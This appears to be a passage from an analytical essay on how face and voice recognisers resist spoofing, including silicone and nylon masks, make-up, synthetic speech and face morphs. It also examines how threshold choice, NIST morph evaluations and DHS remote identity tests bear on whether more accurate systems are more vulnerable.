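The evidence for the prediction comes from tests of the three deep networks in the 2017 comparison of flat attacks. A year later, Bhattacharjee, Mohammadi and Marcel, in *Spoofing Deep Face Recognition with Custom Silicone Masks*, tested the same networks on flexible masks of six people. A special-effects company made the masks from 3D scans, photographs and measurements of each face, for about $4,000 each. The researchers filmed 160 attacks under four kinds of lighting, some with a person wearing the mask and some with the mask on a stand.

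| Network | HTER in the mask test | Silicone mask acceptance | 95% interval | Flat attack acceptance in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 0.0% | 22.6% | 16.4–29.9% | 99.9% |
| LightCNN | 3.3% | 42.1% | 34.4–50.2% | 99.8% |
| VGG-Face | 3.9% | 57.9% | 49.8–65.6% | 97.0% |

FaceNet accepted the most photos and screens but the fewest masks, while VGG-Face accepted the fewest photos and screens but the most masks. This is the predicted pattern. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that masks fooled the networks less often than flat attacks because they were less realistic, but they do not discuss why the networks ranked differently on the two kinds of attack.

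The choice of thresholds may explain much of the gap between the two networks. The researchers set each threshold at the EER, using the test data itself. FaceNet separated genuine users from impostors without error, so a range of thresholds would have worked equally well, and a lower one in that range would have let in more masks. At its threshold, VGG-Face accepted 4.2% of impostors. Raising that threshold to reach an FMR of 0.1% would also have kept out some of the masks. Both changes would narrow the gap, and they might reverse it.

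There were also only six masks. Each accounts for about 17 percentage points of the acceptance rate, so the 35-point gap between FaceNet and VGG-Face corresponds to about two masks. As in the 2017 study, the published intervals seem to ignore this grouping by mask, so they are probably too narrow. With only three networks, the order would match the prediction by chance one time in six.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also measured vulnerability by dividing the mask acceptance rate by the FMR, and counted any system above 10 as highly vulnerable. LightCNN and VGG-Face both score about 14. FaceNet's FMR was zero, so its ratio has no upper limit, and it would rank as the most vulnerable even though it accepted the fewest masks. The ratio is therefore a poor way to compare systems of different accuracy.

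If the results for both rigid and silicone masks are right, the recognisers may have improved in different ways. ISV improves mainly by ignoring the circumstances of a picture, and in the rigid-mask test it was trained on just eight people, very few for learning the fine differences between faces. The deep networks were trained on thousands, and LightCNN, which accepted fewer silicone masks than VGG-Face, was trained on about 30 times as many people. Perhaps training on more people led it to make finer distinctions, but this is a guess, because the two networks differ in many other respects. Researchers could test it by training one network design on growing numbers of people, then showing every version the same masks and photographs of the same targets.

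### Silicone masks on commercial software

In *Custom silicone Face Masks* (2019), Ramachandra, Venkatesh and colleagues tested two commercial recognisers, Neurotechnology's VeriLook and Cognitec's FaceVACS. They mounted silicone masks of eight people on stands, gave them artificial eyes and photographed them with three phones. For each recogniser, they used the manufacturer's threshold.

| Phone | VeriLook, FMR 0.1% | FaceVACS, FMR 0.1% | Either product, FMR 0.01% |
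|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone X | 10.1% | 19.0% | 0% |
| Samsung S7 | 12.2% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Samsung S8 | 28.2% | 20.5% | 0% |

Neither product rejected a genuine user at either threshold, so the operator could keep out all of these masks by choosing the stricter setting, with no visible inconvenience to users. No threshold could have done this for flat attacks on the 2017 networks, because the pictures scored too much like the people themselves. The contrast supports the distinction between copying a face and approximating it, although the test had only 88 to 100 genuine comparisons per phone, all with the same eight people and in good indoor light.

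Ramachandra and colleagues observe that the commercial products seem less vulnerable than the academic networks, but the comparison is unfair. LightCNN and VGG-Face operated at thresholds that accepted 3% to 4% of impostors, at least 30 times the nominal false match rate of the commercial products. The masks and cameras also differed.

The study cannot show how accuracy affects vulnerability either, because both products recognised everyone. The researchers describe VeriLook as the more vulnerable, but on the iPhone it accepted fewer masks than FaceVACS. Across all three phones, VeriLook accepted about 16% of the mask images and FaceVACS 15%, a difference too small to be meaningful with only eight masks.

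### Make-up and printed nylon

Make-up produces a much weaker likeness than masks do. Rathgeb and colleagues took their attacks from video tutorials in which people made themselves up to resemble someone else, often a celebrity. On the commercial recogniser's scale, strangers scored 0.057 on average, the made-up attackers 0.168 and genuine users 0.945, which gives the make-up a λ of about 0.13. A few attempts scored far above the average, with the best at 0.837, which is why the recogniser accepted some attacks even at an FMR of 0.01%.

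Rathgeb and colleagues attacked a single recogniser, so their acceptance rates don't bear on whether accuracy matters. But they also built a detector from the embeddings of two networks, FaceNet and the more accurate ArcFace. Because many honest users wear make-up, the detector has to look for signs of impersonation rather than make-up itself. It compares the enrolled photo with the new image by subtracting one embedding from the other, number by number, and passes the 512 differences to a classifier. The classifier learns to distinguish differences typical of an impersonator from those typical of the same person on another day.

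There were too few real attacks to train on, so the researchers made 3,290 artificial ones. They warped a photo of one person until the face had the target's shape, then used a neural network to transfer the target's make-up to it. On the real attacks, the detector's equal error rate was 3.3% with FaceNet's embeddings and 0.7% with ArcFace's. A detector given only the new image's ArcFace embedding had an equal error rate of 38.8%, little better than guessing, so detection depended on the comparison with the enrolled photo.

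The better result with ArcFace fits the idea that accurate networks preserve finer differences between people, but two networks and one set of attacks are limited evidence. It is also unclear how much the detector adds to an ordinary similarity score. The commercial recogniser accepted 2.1% of the attacks at a threshold that rejected 0.08% of genuine users, which is already better than the result for the FaceNet version of the detector. The two tests used different genuine images, and many in the detector's test were nearly identical pairs, which are easy to accept.

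Printed nylon masks reproduce a picture of a face on stretchable fabric, which distorts the picture as it stretches over the wearer's head. For *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) bought 28 of these masks from an online seller and collected 51,218 attack images, with people and mannequins wearing the masks on the front or the back of the head. They then tested five systems for presentation attack detection (PAD). For masks that people wore over their faces, the best system had an equal error rate of about 2% and the worst about 17%. Manasa and colleagues call the masks a significant threat, but they did not measure how often a face recogniser accepts one as the target.

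### Synthetic voices

Research on voices includes a larger comparison than any of the mask studies. Speaker verification works much like face verification, with recordings instead of images, and ISV modelling came from speaker recognition. An attacker can use software to imitate the enrolled speaker.

In *To what extent can ASV systems naturally defend against spoofing attacks?*, Jung, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested eight automatic speaker verification (ASV) systems on the same 29 kinds of synthetic or converted speech. The systems ranged from a Gaussian mixture model to a recent neural network that uses features from a large speech model. All but the oldest were trained on the same collection of celebrity recordings, although the large speech model had also been trained on other speech. None was trained to detect fake voices.

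The ordinary EER fell from 13.00% for the oldest system to 0.60% for the newest. The spoofing EER, which is calculated with imitations of the target in place of the impostors, fell from 36.71% to 11.16%. More accurate speaker recognisers were therefore also better at telling a person from an imitation of that person, as predicted for approximate likenesses.

Newer speech software generally fooled the recognisers more often, and Jung and colleagues conclude that imitation is improving faster than recognition. But the group of imitations that was hardest to reject used unit selection, an older technique that joins snippets of recorded speech. Those snippets can come from the target's own recordings, so the technique is closer to copying a voice than to approximating it, much as a photograph copies a face.

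The spoofing EER and attack acceptance can move in opposite directions. The spoofing EER is the error rate at the threshold where imitations are accepted as often as genuine users are rejected, and impostor attempts are not used to set that threshold. In the worked example with photographs, the spoofing EER would fall from 40% for the weak system to 25% for the strong one, while attack acceptance at an FMR of 0.1% rises from 28% to nearly 100%.

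Something similar could be true of the voices. If the scores followed the same normal distributions as in the worked example, the published error rates would mean that λ fell from about 0.70 with the oldest recogniser to 0.52 with the newest. But at an FMR of 0.1%, the share of imitations accepted would rise from about 6% to 31%, because the newest recogniser's genuine and attack scores are both further above strangers' scores. The ordinary and spoofing error rates come from different collections of recordings, so these figures are not estimates of how the systems would perform, but they show that a recogniser can become better at telling imitations from the real speaker and still accept more of them.

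## Morphed and swapped faces: evidence from many algorithms

Most of the comparisons so far involved eight recognisers or fewer. NIST ran a much larger one using morphs, which are images that blend two people's faces. More accurate algorithms generally accepted more morphs, but NIST set every threshold to the same false match rate (FMR). In a smaller study, a newer recogniser accepted more morphs of one kind than an older one did when both were set to the same FMR, but far fewer when both were set to reject the same share of genuine users.

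### How two people share a passport

In a typical morphing attack, two people who look fairly alike combine their photographs, and one of them uses the result to apply for a passport. Ngan and Grother (2025) explain in *FATE MORPH Part 4B* that if the agency accepts the picture, both people can use the passport, because the morph resembles each of them enough to convince a border guard or a recogniser.

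According to Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving*, Slovenia's interior ministry described a group of passengers who passed through automatic border gates with morphed passports in 2020, before a Polish border guard caught one of them. People paid between 15,000 and 30,000 euros for such passports.

Older morphing tools find matching points on the two faces, such as the corners of the eyes, warp both faces so that those points line up at their average positions, and blend the pixels. Some newer tools convert each face into a list of numbers, average the two lists and use a generative network to generate a new face from the result.

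In a presentation attack, someone shows the camera a false picture to match a genuine enrolled reference. The usual morphing attack puts the false image in the reference instead. The person at the camera shows their own face, so presentation attack detection (PAD) at the gate has no false picture to detect. Ngan and Grother note that someone applying for a document remotely could also hold a printed morph up to the camera, but most studies compare image files directly.

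Morphs are still relevant because in both morphing and presentation attacks the recogniser compares a face with a picture that resembles it and checks whether the score reaches the threshold. Morphs tend to score between impostors and genuine users, so they are approximate likenesses, as masks are. They are also cheap to make, so researchers can test hundreds or thousands of them instead of six. The results may not apply to printed photos, which resemble the target more closely and pass through a printer and a second camera.

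### Counting a successful morph

A morph succeeds only if it matches everyone blended into it. The usual measure is the mated morph presentation match rate (MMPMR):

$$\mathrm{MMPMR}(\tau)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\Bigl[\min_{n=1,\dots,N_m} s_{m,n}\ge\tau\Bigr]$$

*M* is the number of morphs, *N* is the number of people in morph *m* (usually two), and *s* is the similarity between the morph and a photo of person *n*. The bracket is 1 if the morph's lowest score reaches the threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. A morph that scores 0.7 with one person and 0.4 with the other fails at a threshold of 0.5.

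Because both people must match, a recogniser that often rejects genuine users looks especially resistant to morphs. Suppose its false non-match rate (FNMR) is 50%. Even a picture that resembled both people perfectly would match them both only about a quarter of the time, if the two results were independent. The earlier correction for rejected users therefore needs a square:

$$R_{\text{morph}}(\tau)=\frac{\mathrm{MMPMR}(\tau)}{\bigl(1-\mathrm{FNMR}(\tau)\bigr)^2}$$

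### NIST's comparison

NIST's continuing evaluation, *FATE MORPH*, plots each algorithm's MMPMR against its FNMR on ordinary photographs. It calculates both rates at the threshold where the algorithm accepts one impostor in 10,000, an FMR of 0.01%. Most of the algorithms come from NIST's general test of face verification and were not necessarily designed to handle morphs. A separate track tests recognisers built to resist morphing.

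Mei Ngan, a NIST computer scientist, summarised the results at a conference in 2020: "the more accurate the algorithm, the more vulnerable it is to morphing attacks". Biometric Update's *Face morphing threat to biometric identity credentials’ trustworthiness a growing problem* adds that the algorithms most likely to reject a morph were also the most likely to reject a genuine match.

Two years later, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022) showed the plot in *FRVT MORPH* with one corner marked for accurate but vulnerable algorithms and another for inaccurate but resistant ones. One axis runs from an FNMR of 0.2% to 50%, and the other from an MMPMR of about 1% to 90%. The slides give numbers for only four algorithms, none of them among the most or least accurate.

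| Algorithm | Purpose | FNMR | MMPMR | MMPMR ÷ squared genuine acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cybercore-002 | General | Under 1% | 24% | 24% |
| visteam_003 | General | 1.2% | 39% | 40% |
| tinkoff-001 | General | 2.4% | 11% | 12% |
| visteam_001 | Resisting morphs | 11.2% | 4.8% | 6% |

(The slides call the second algorithm "generic", and its position on the plot suggests that it is visteam_003.)

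The three general algorithms differ far more in vulnerability than in accuracy. visteam_003 rejected slightly more genuine users than cybercore-002, yet its acceptance rate for morphs was 15 percentage points higher. NIST seems to have singled out cybercore-002 and tinkoff-001 because they came closest to being both accurate and resistant, so they are probably not typical. But they show that an algorithm can have an FNMR of 1% or 2% without accepting most morphs.

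The algorithm built to resist morphs kept out about 95% of them, but it also rejected one genuine user in nine, which would cause long queues at a border gate. Its tendency to reject genuine users explains only a small part of its resistance, since its corrected rate is still 6%, compared with 40% for visteam_003. But a general algorithm with a stricter threshold might do just as well. To find out, NIST would need to compare the two algorithms over a range of thresholds.

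NIST's evaluation is the best evidence that vulnerability rises with accuracy at a fixed FMR, because it tested so many algorithms on the same morphs under the same rule. But some of the trend across the whole plot must come from the least accurate algorithms, which reject up to half of genuine users and so could hardly match two people to one morph. The trend among algorithms accurate enough to deploy is more relevant, but too few figures have been published to measure it.

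### Seven years of newer versions

Following the same developers over time avoids some of these differences between algorithms. In May 2026, Ngan showed results for Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Neurotechnology and ROC (the company that made ROC-SDK). Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that these developers' miss rates had fallen substantially over seven years, while their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all.

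This is stronger evidence that accurate algorithms are vulnerable than that vulnerability rises with accuracy. If greater accuracy always brought greater vulnerability, morph acceptance should have risen as miss rates fell, but the article describes it as staying fairly flat. Acceptance may already have been too high to rise much, as with printed photos, or the developers may have made other changes that offset the effect. The article gives no figures for individual developers, so it is hard to tell.

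Annalisa Franco, a morphing researcher at the University of Bologna, was more optimistic. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*, Franco's early results indicate that recognisers are getting better at resisting morphs, but that the attacks are also improving. A recogniser could therefore get better at resisting old morphs but remain about as vulnerable overall because of new ones. Franco used a different measure, which counts how many photos of each person match a morph and on how many recognisers.

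Ngan has also suggested that the problem might go away if developers made algorithms that could tell twins apart. This is hard for current software. In one example from NIST slides on twins and siblings, an Idemia algorithm gave two different people a score that fewer than one pair of strangers in two million would reach. Twins have little effect on an ordinary FMR, because few pairs of strangers look that much alike. A developer can therefore greatly improve a recogniser's measured accuracy without improving its ability to detect the small differences between a morph and the people in it.

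### The "morphing attack paradox"

Kessler, Raja and colleagues (2023), in *Towards minimizing efforts for Morphing Attacks*, reported the same pattern with six recognisers and called it the "morphing attack paradox". They used portraits of 3,337 people and four morphing tools. They paired some people at random within the same sex, ethnicity and approximate age, and used a recogniser's embeddings to pair others who looked alike. Morphs of the lookalike pairs were more successful.

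Kessler and colleagues set the thresholds of four open-source recognisers at an FMR of 0.1%, using 500 people from the same collection. The table below shows the results for random pairs and the UBO morpher, one of the two strongest tools. They published the sum of MMPMR and FNMR, so I subtracted the FNMR to get the MMPMRs in the table.

| Recogniser | FNMR | MMPMR | MMPMR ÷ squared genuine acceptance |
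|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0.4% | 72% | 72% |
| ArcFace | 5.1% | 27% | 30% |
| VGG-Face | 31.8% | 10% | 22% |
| DeepFace | 78.4% | About 1% | 1–25% |

The more accurate recogniser accepted more morphs in every case, and the order was the same with the other three morphing tools. Rejected users explain most of the difference between ArcFace and VGG-Face, but very little of the difference between MagFace and ArcFace, which only shrinks from 45 to 42 percentage points after correcting for them. The comparison between MagFace and ArcFace is better evidence than most of the small comparisons, because both networks were reasonably accurate and neither was near the ceiling.

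Four recognisers would still fall into this order by chance one time in 24. The results for DeepFace are also strange. It rejected nearly four in five genuine users, mostly in frontal portraits with neutral expressions, although the original DeepFace was more than 97% accurate on the harder photographs of the LFW benchmark. As with SphereFace in the medical-mask test, the software version or the way it cropped the faces may not have suited the images.

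The other two recognisers, both commercial products, were the most vulnerable. They accepted nearly every morph made by the stronger tools, even those made from random pairs. Kessler and colleagues used the vendors' thresholds for an FMR of 0.1%. On these portraits, those thresholds may have been more lenient or stricter than the calibrated thresholds of the open-source recognisers. Their table of FNMRs covers only the four open-source recognisers, so it doesn't show whether the commercial products were also the most accurate.

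Kessler and colleagues explain the paradox by arguing that a recogniser with a low FNMR tolerates large differences between two pictures of one person, so it also tolerates the differences between a person and a morph. But their score distributions complicate this explanation. MagFace was the best of the four at telling morphs from genuine users, and its scores for the two overlapped only slightly, whereas DeepFace sometimes scored a morph as closer to a person than another photo of that person. MagFace accepted so many morphs because its threshold lay well below its scores for both morphs and genuine users.

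A stricter threshold could therefore have made MagFace much less vulnerable while rejecting few additional genuine users. ArcFace and the two commercial products had more overlap between the two groups, so they would have had to reject many more genuine users to reduce their vulnerability as much.

The researchers also found that MagFace's embeddings were more useful for detecting morphs. They trained a classifier on the difference between the embeddings of a suspect picture and a trusted photo, much as Rathgeb and colleagues did to detect make-up. When both detectors were set to catch 90% of morphs, the one based on MagFace wrongly flagged about half as many honest pairs as the one based on ArcFace. In NIST's tests, whether the MagFace detector did better depended on the set of morphs and the detector's setting.

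### The same claim tested on older methods

In *Vulnerability Analysis of Face Morphing Attacks from Landmarks and Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020), Sarkar, Korshunov and colleagues also concluded that more accurate systems are more vulnerable to morphs. They tested FaceNet, ArcFace and VGG-Face, along with two older methods, inter-session variability (ISV) modelling and a comparison of Gabor filter responses. They repeated the conclusion in *Are GAN-based Morphs Threatening Face Recognition?* (2022), which added a new kind of morph and left out the Gabor method.

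The researchers used morphs both as enrolled references and as probes. The second use is closer to a presentation attack. The table shows some of their MMPMRs at an FMR of 0.1%. FRLL, FERET and FRGC are collections of portraits. OpenCV is a tool that blends pixels, and MIPGAN-II is a generative method.

| System | FRLL, OpenCV, as reference | FRLL, OpenCV, as probe | FERET, OpenCV, as probe | FRGC, OpenCV, as probe | FRLL, MIPGAN-II, as probe |
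|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 83.3% | 72.0% | 40.6% | 5.9% | 62.7% |
| ArcFace | 59.8% | 73.8% | 35.2% | 10.8% | 46.5% |
| VGG-Face | 39.7% | 48.6% | 21.0% | 4.5% | 30.4% |
| ISV | 59.8% | 97.8% | 58.4% | 6.5% | 23.7% |
| Gabor | 87.2% | 100.0% | 90.9% | 80.8% | Not tested |

Sarkar and colleagues based their conclusion mainly on FaceNet and VGG-Face. The 2020 paper compares these two networks 22 times, and FaceNet accepted more morphs in 20 of those comparisons. Both exceptions were on FERET with StyleGAN2 morphs, which rarely fooled either network.

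ArcFace accepted more morphs than FaceNet in 11 of the 22 comparisons and fewer in the other 11, so these comparisons do not show which of the two is more vulnerable. Sarkar and colleagues report LFW accuracies of 99.63% for FaceNet and 99.53% for ArcFace, but ArcFace scored 99.83% in other published tests, which would make it the more accurate network.

The results for ISV, an older method, contradict the conclusion more directly. It accepted 97.8% of the FRLL morphs in one probe test, far more than FaceNet or ArcFace. In eight of the 11 probe tests in 2020, it accepted more morphs than any of the three networks. The 2020 paper does not give ISV's accuracy on these portraits, but ISV was clearly less accurate than FaceNet and VGG-Face in the 2017 comparison. If the same was true in 2020, the least accurate of these four recognisers was often the most vulnerable.

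ISV may have done so badly because of how the morphs were made. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that pixel-blending tools leave traces of the original pixels, which recognisers pick up. ISV describes small blocks of pixels, so such traces might affect it more than they affect a deep network. With MIPGAN-II, which generates a new face, ISV was the least vulnerable of the four systems on both FRLL and FERET. But the researchers' version of MIPGAN-II also adjusts each morph until a face recognition network rates it as similar to both people, so these morphs may have been particularly well suited to fooling networks.

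This explanation is incomplete, because ISV also accepted 43.6% of the FRLL probes made with StyleGAN2, another generative method. The researchers also chose the FRLL thresholds from only 1,984 impostor comparisons when the morphs were references and 4,153 when they were probes. An FMR of 0.1% corresponds to about two false matches in the first case and four in the second, so one unusually similar pair could shift the threshold considerably.

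The Gabor results also need caution. On FRGC, the Gabor method accepted 75.8% of StyleGAN2 morphs as probes but only 0.6% as references, while the networks accepted 1% or fewer in both cases. Such a large difference suggests that something other than facial likeness affected its scores. Even without the Gabor method, ISV's results show that the ranking of recognisers by vulnerability depends on the kind of morph.

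### Face-swapped video

A swapped face is meant to look like one target, while a morph is meant to look like two people. In the 2019 face-swap study, FaceNet accepted 95.00% of the better swaps and VGG-Face accepted 85.62%. The two systems rank in the same order for photos, screens and most morphs.

Researchers at the Idiap institute have compared FaceNet with VGG-Face on flat attacks, silicone masks, face swaps and morphs, and FaceNet was usually the more vulnerable. These results are not separate confirmations of a general rule, because they all compare the same two networks. If something other than its accuracy makes FaceNet easier to fool, such as its training images, it would affect every comparison.

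Silicone masks were the exception, but the thresholds used in that test may explain why their result was reversed. A study of morphs tested more directly how the choice of threshold affects such comparisons.

### Fixing the false match rate or the false non-match rate

In *Robustness of Facial Recognition to GAN-based Face-morphing Attacks*, Marriott, Romdhani and colleagues (2020) compared a recogniser from 2017 with one from 2019 based on ArcFace. They took one photo of each of 5,478 people in LFW. For each person, they picked the most similar-looking of 50 randomly chosen others, then morphed the pair in two ways.

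The midpoint method finds the numbers from which a generative network can reproduce each face, averages the two sets and generates a face from the result. The dual biometric method searches for a face whose embedding is close to the embeddings of both people. The researchers compared each morph with the same photos they used to make it, which gives the attacker an advantage.

| Threshold rule | Recogniser | FMR | FNMR | Midpoint MMPMR | Dual biometric MMPMR |
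|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same FMR | 2017 | 0.001% | 0.73% | 1.99% | 3.88% |
| Same FMR | 2019 | 0.001% | 0.25% | 2.96% | 2.34% |
| Same FNMR as 2017 | 2019 | 0.00018% | 0.73% | 0.07% | 0.00% |

At the same FMR, the newer recogniser accepted more of the midpoint morphs than the older one and fewer of the others. When the researchers raised its threshold until it rejected as many genuine users as the older one, it accepted almost no morphs of either kind. The number of successful midpoint morphs fell from about 160 to about four.

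The newer recogniser separated morphs from genuine users better than the older one did, but it improved even more at separating impostors from genuine users. The threshold for a given FMR depends only on impostor scores, so it fell relative to the morphs' scores, and more midpoint morphs scored above it. Marriott and colleagues therefore recommend that operators also consider morph scores when choosing a threshold.

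The worked example from earlier shows why the two rules can lead to opposite conclusions. As before, genuine scores average *g* and a likeness averages λ*g*, on a scale where impostors average 0. If the threshold is *z* above the impostor average under one rule, and *c* below the genuine average under the other, the acceptance rates are

$$A_{\text{fixed FMR}}=\Phi(\lambda g-z),\qquad A_{\text{fixed FNMR}}=\Phi\bigl(c-(1-\lambda)g\bigr)$$

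As the recogniser improves, *g* rises. If λ stays fixed at a value between 0 and 1, the first rate rises towards 100% and the second falls towards zero. The table gives both rates for the weak system (*g* = 3) and the strong one (*g* = 8). It uses *z* = 3.09, for an FMR of 0.1%, and *c* = 2.33, for an FNMR of 1%. As before, λ is one half for the morph and five-sixths for the photograph.

| Likeness | Threshold rule | Weak system accepts | Strong system accepts |
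|---|---|---|---|
| Morph, matched with one person | FMR of 0.1% | 6% | 82% |
| Morph, matched with one person | FNMR of 1% | 80% | 5% |
| Photograph | FMR of 0.1% | 28% | Nearly 100% |
| Photograph | FNMR of 1% | 97% | 84% |

A system would be less likely to match both people in a morph than just one, but the direction would be the same. The weak system would also accept a quarter of ordinary impostors at an FNMR of 1%, so no border agency would use it at that setting.

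An agency that switches to more accurate software can keep the same FMR, in which case fewer travellers will have trouble at the gate but more morphs may get through. It can also accept as many false rejections as before and use the improvement to keep out morphs. The correlation that NIST found at a fixed FMR therefore applies to agencies that keep their FMR fixed, but better recognition does not have to make an agency more vulnerable.

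Marriott and colleagues' evidence for this is limited, because they tested only two recognisers and their morphs rarely succeeded even at the more lenient thresholds. Three of the four researchers worked for Idemia, which sells face recognition software and so has an interest in showing that better recognition helps. Raising the newer recogniser's threshold cut its FMR to about a fifth of its earlier value and its acceptance of midpoint morphs to about a fortieth. This is surprising, because a stricter threshold would normally remove a larger share of impostors, who score lower than morphs. Perhaps a few very similar or mislabelled people in LFW kept the FMR from falling further. The overlap that Kessler and colleagues found for ArcFace suggests that stronger morphs would be harder to keep out.

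Printed photographs would be harder to reject than morphs. In the worked example, holding the FNMR fixed lets the strong system reject nearly all the morphs, but it still accepts 84% of the photographs. The more closely an image resembles the real person, the harder it is for a stricter threshold to reject the image without also rejecting that person.

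## Tests of deployed products

A stricter threshold does little to keep out printed photographs, so phones and online identity checks need other defences. Besides presentation attack detection (PAD), a product may have a limit on failed attempts and a depth sensor that can detect a flat image. A new phone can therefore be much harder to fool than an old one, even if its recogniser accepts more photographs when tested alone.

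### How the parts combine

If every attempt has to pass both the recogniser and PAD, the share of attacks that get through is

$$A_{\text{product}} = A \times m$$

where *A* is the recogniser's attack acceptance rate and *m* is the share of those accepted attacks that PAD misses. Suppose an old phone has no PAD and a recogniser that accepts 36% of photographs, as inter-session variability (ISV) modelling did at its strict threshold in 2017. A new phone has a recogniser that accepts 99.8%, like FaceNet, and PAD that misses 1.7%. The old phone lets in 36% of the photographs and the new one 1.7%. The result for the new phone depends almost entirely on PAD.

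Retries raise the risk. If attempts were independent, an attacker with *n* tries would succeed with probability

$$1-(1-A_{\text{product}})^n$$

If attempts were independent, five tries would raise an attacker's chance of success from 1.7% to about 8%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a print that presentation attack detection (PAD) rejects once will often fail again. Retries also help genuine users. A phone that rejects 5% of genuine attempts would reject only about one user in 400 twice in a row, again assuming independence, so its maker can use stricter checks without locking out many users.

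### Matching and attack detection in separate tracks

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests software for remote identity validation, which banks and government services use to check new customers online. The customer photographs an identity document and takes a selfie. The software checks that the document is genuine, compares the selfie with the document's photo, and runs PAD on the selfie.

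DHS measured these three steps in separate tracks, first in a 2024 demonstration and then in the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR). In the matching tracks, impostors showed their own faces. In the PAD tracks, the software only had to detect attacks. Neither type of track measured how often a matcher accepts a photo or mask of the target, as NIST's morph evaluation did for blended faces.

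Most matchers performed well, but some did very badly. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*, nine of the 16 matchers in the 2024 demonstration rejected fewer than 1% of genuine users at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.01%, but the worst matched nobody. More than half of the errors occurred when the software tried to extract the face from the document.

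In the 2025 rally, ten of 16 matchers met all of DHS's minimum thresholds and five met its stricter goals, while three rejected more than half of genuine users. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* also reports that the median system's error rate was 11 times as high for impostors demographically similar to their targets. These were zero-effort impostors, not the presentation attackers that the headline implies.

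Presentation attack detection (PAD) varied more. The 2024 demonstration included 15 passive systems, which analyse a picture or video that the user has already taken, and six active ones, which require an action such as blinking or turning the head. About 660 volunteers took part, and testers carried out more than 1,200 attacks. Two passive and two active systems stopped every attack. The median system missed 2% of attacks that used printed photos or screens, but one missed 88%.

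The 2025 rally tested 12 passive and six active systems. Eight of the passive systems rejected few enough genuine users to satisfy DHS, but only one caught enough attacks. Three of the active systems caught enough attacks, and two rejected few enough genuine users. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* gives error rates for three of the strongest systems.

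| PAD system | Type | Genuine users rejected | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | Passive | Under 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Idemia Public Security | Active | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| PAD-A2 | Active | About 6% | 0% |

PAD-A2 stopped every attack but rejected slightly more users than the 5% limit allowed. An operator more worried about turning customers away than about accepting attacks would choose Paravision's system instead.

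A product that combines PAD, matching and document checks can perform much worse than each part does alone. SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) summarises a DHS analysis of 3,024 such combinations. The median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% of the combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use. Three independent checks that each accepted 77% of genuine users would together accept about the same share as the median combination. SAIC's laboratory carries out tests for DHS, and the company promotes independent testing as a service, so it has a commercial reason to stress poor results. Still, the figure shows that a matcher's accuracy can be a poor guide to how well the whole product performs.

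### The same software on different phones

PAD performance also depends on the camera and the light. In DHS-sponsored research, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial passive systems (*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*). In September 2024, 634 volunteers took selfies with an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. Some took them with staff guidance, in office light or near darkness. All the volunteers also used an app that took the picture automatically in a well-lit room.

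The vendors had set their software to reject 1% of genuine users. Howard and colleagues compared each system's rejection rate on its worst phone with a 3% limit. They counted a failure to respond as a rejection. The last column below gives their statistical model's estimate for a typical system and phone.

| Conditions | Systems under 3% | Range of rejection rates on the worst phone | Typical rejection rate |
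|---|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff guidance | 7 of 9 | 0–44% | 1.4% |
| Automatic capture | 4 of 9 | 0–39% | 2.8% |
| Low light, with staff guidance | 1 of 9 | 2–66% | 5.4% |

One PAD system rejected no users in office light, but in low light it rejected 66% of users on the iPhone, 38% on the Pixel and 4% on the Galaxy. In the model, the choice of phone accounted for almost as much variation as the choice of vendor.

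Howard and colleagues did not present any attacks or measure matching, so their results are not direct evidence about vulnerability. But they point out that because genuine users far outnumber attackers, an operator who gets many complaints may loosen PAD for everyone, including attackers in good light. The product would then become easier to fool without any change to its recogniser.

### Whether the best matchers were best at detecting attacks

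DHS published the rally results under aliases, but some vendors revealed which entries were theirs. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* names four of the five that met every matching goal. They include Paravision, Incode and Aware, which also entered passive PAD systems.

Paravision did very well in both tracks. Its matcher rejected fewer than 0.08% of genuine users, and its PAD was the only passive system to meet the attack threshold. Incode reports the second-lowest rate of missed attacks among the passive systems, but Paravision puts that rate at roughly 14%, about eight times its own. Aware's passive system also missed the threshold. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports that the system blocked all of the most specialised attacks, so it must have let through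 too many of the simpler ones.

Good matching therefore did not guarantee good attack detection. These results also do not show that the two are positively correlated, because vendors with poor results had little reason to identify themselves. Even a strong correlation could just mean that companies with more money, data and engineers do better at both.

Later rallies may provide better information. *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reported in September 2026 that DHS was adding both to its tests. *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026) reported in October that the department had set out benchmarks for documents, matching, PAD and deepfake detection in the second rally, RIVR-2. DHS plans to name the vendors in RIVR-3, which would let readers compare matching with PAD for every vendor, including those that do badly.

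### Phones and printed photographs

Consumer groups test finished phones by holding up a printed photo of the owner. In 2023, *Smartphones have face recognition that can be easily spoofed with 2D photo*, from the British group Which?, reported that photos unlocked 19 of 48 new phones. Speight's *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* reports that photos fooled 133 of the 208 phones (64%) that Which? tested between October 2022 and March 2026. The share was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025.

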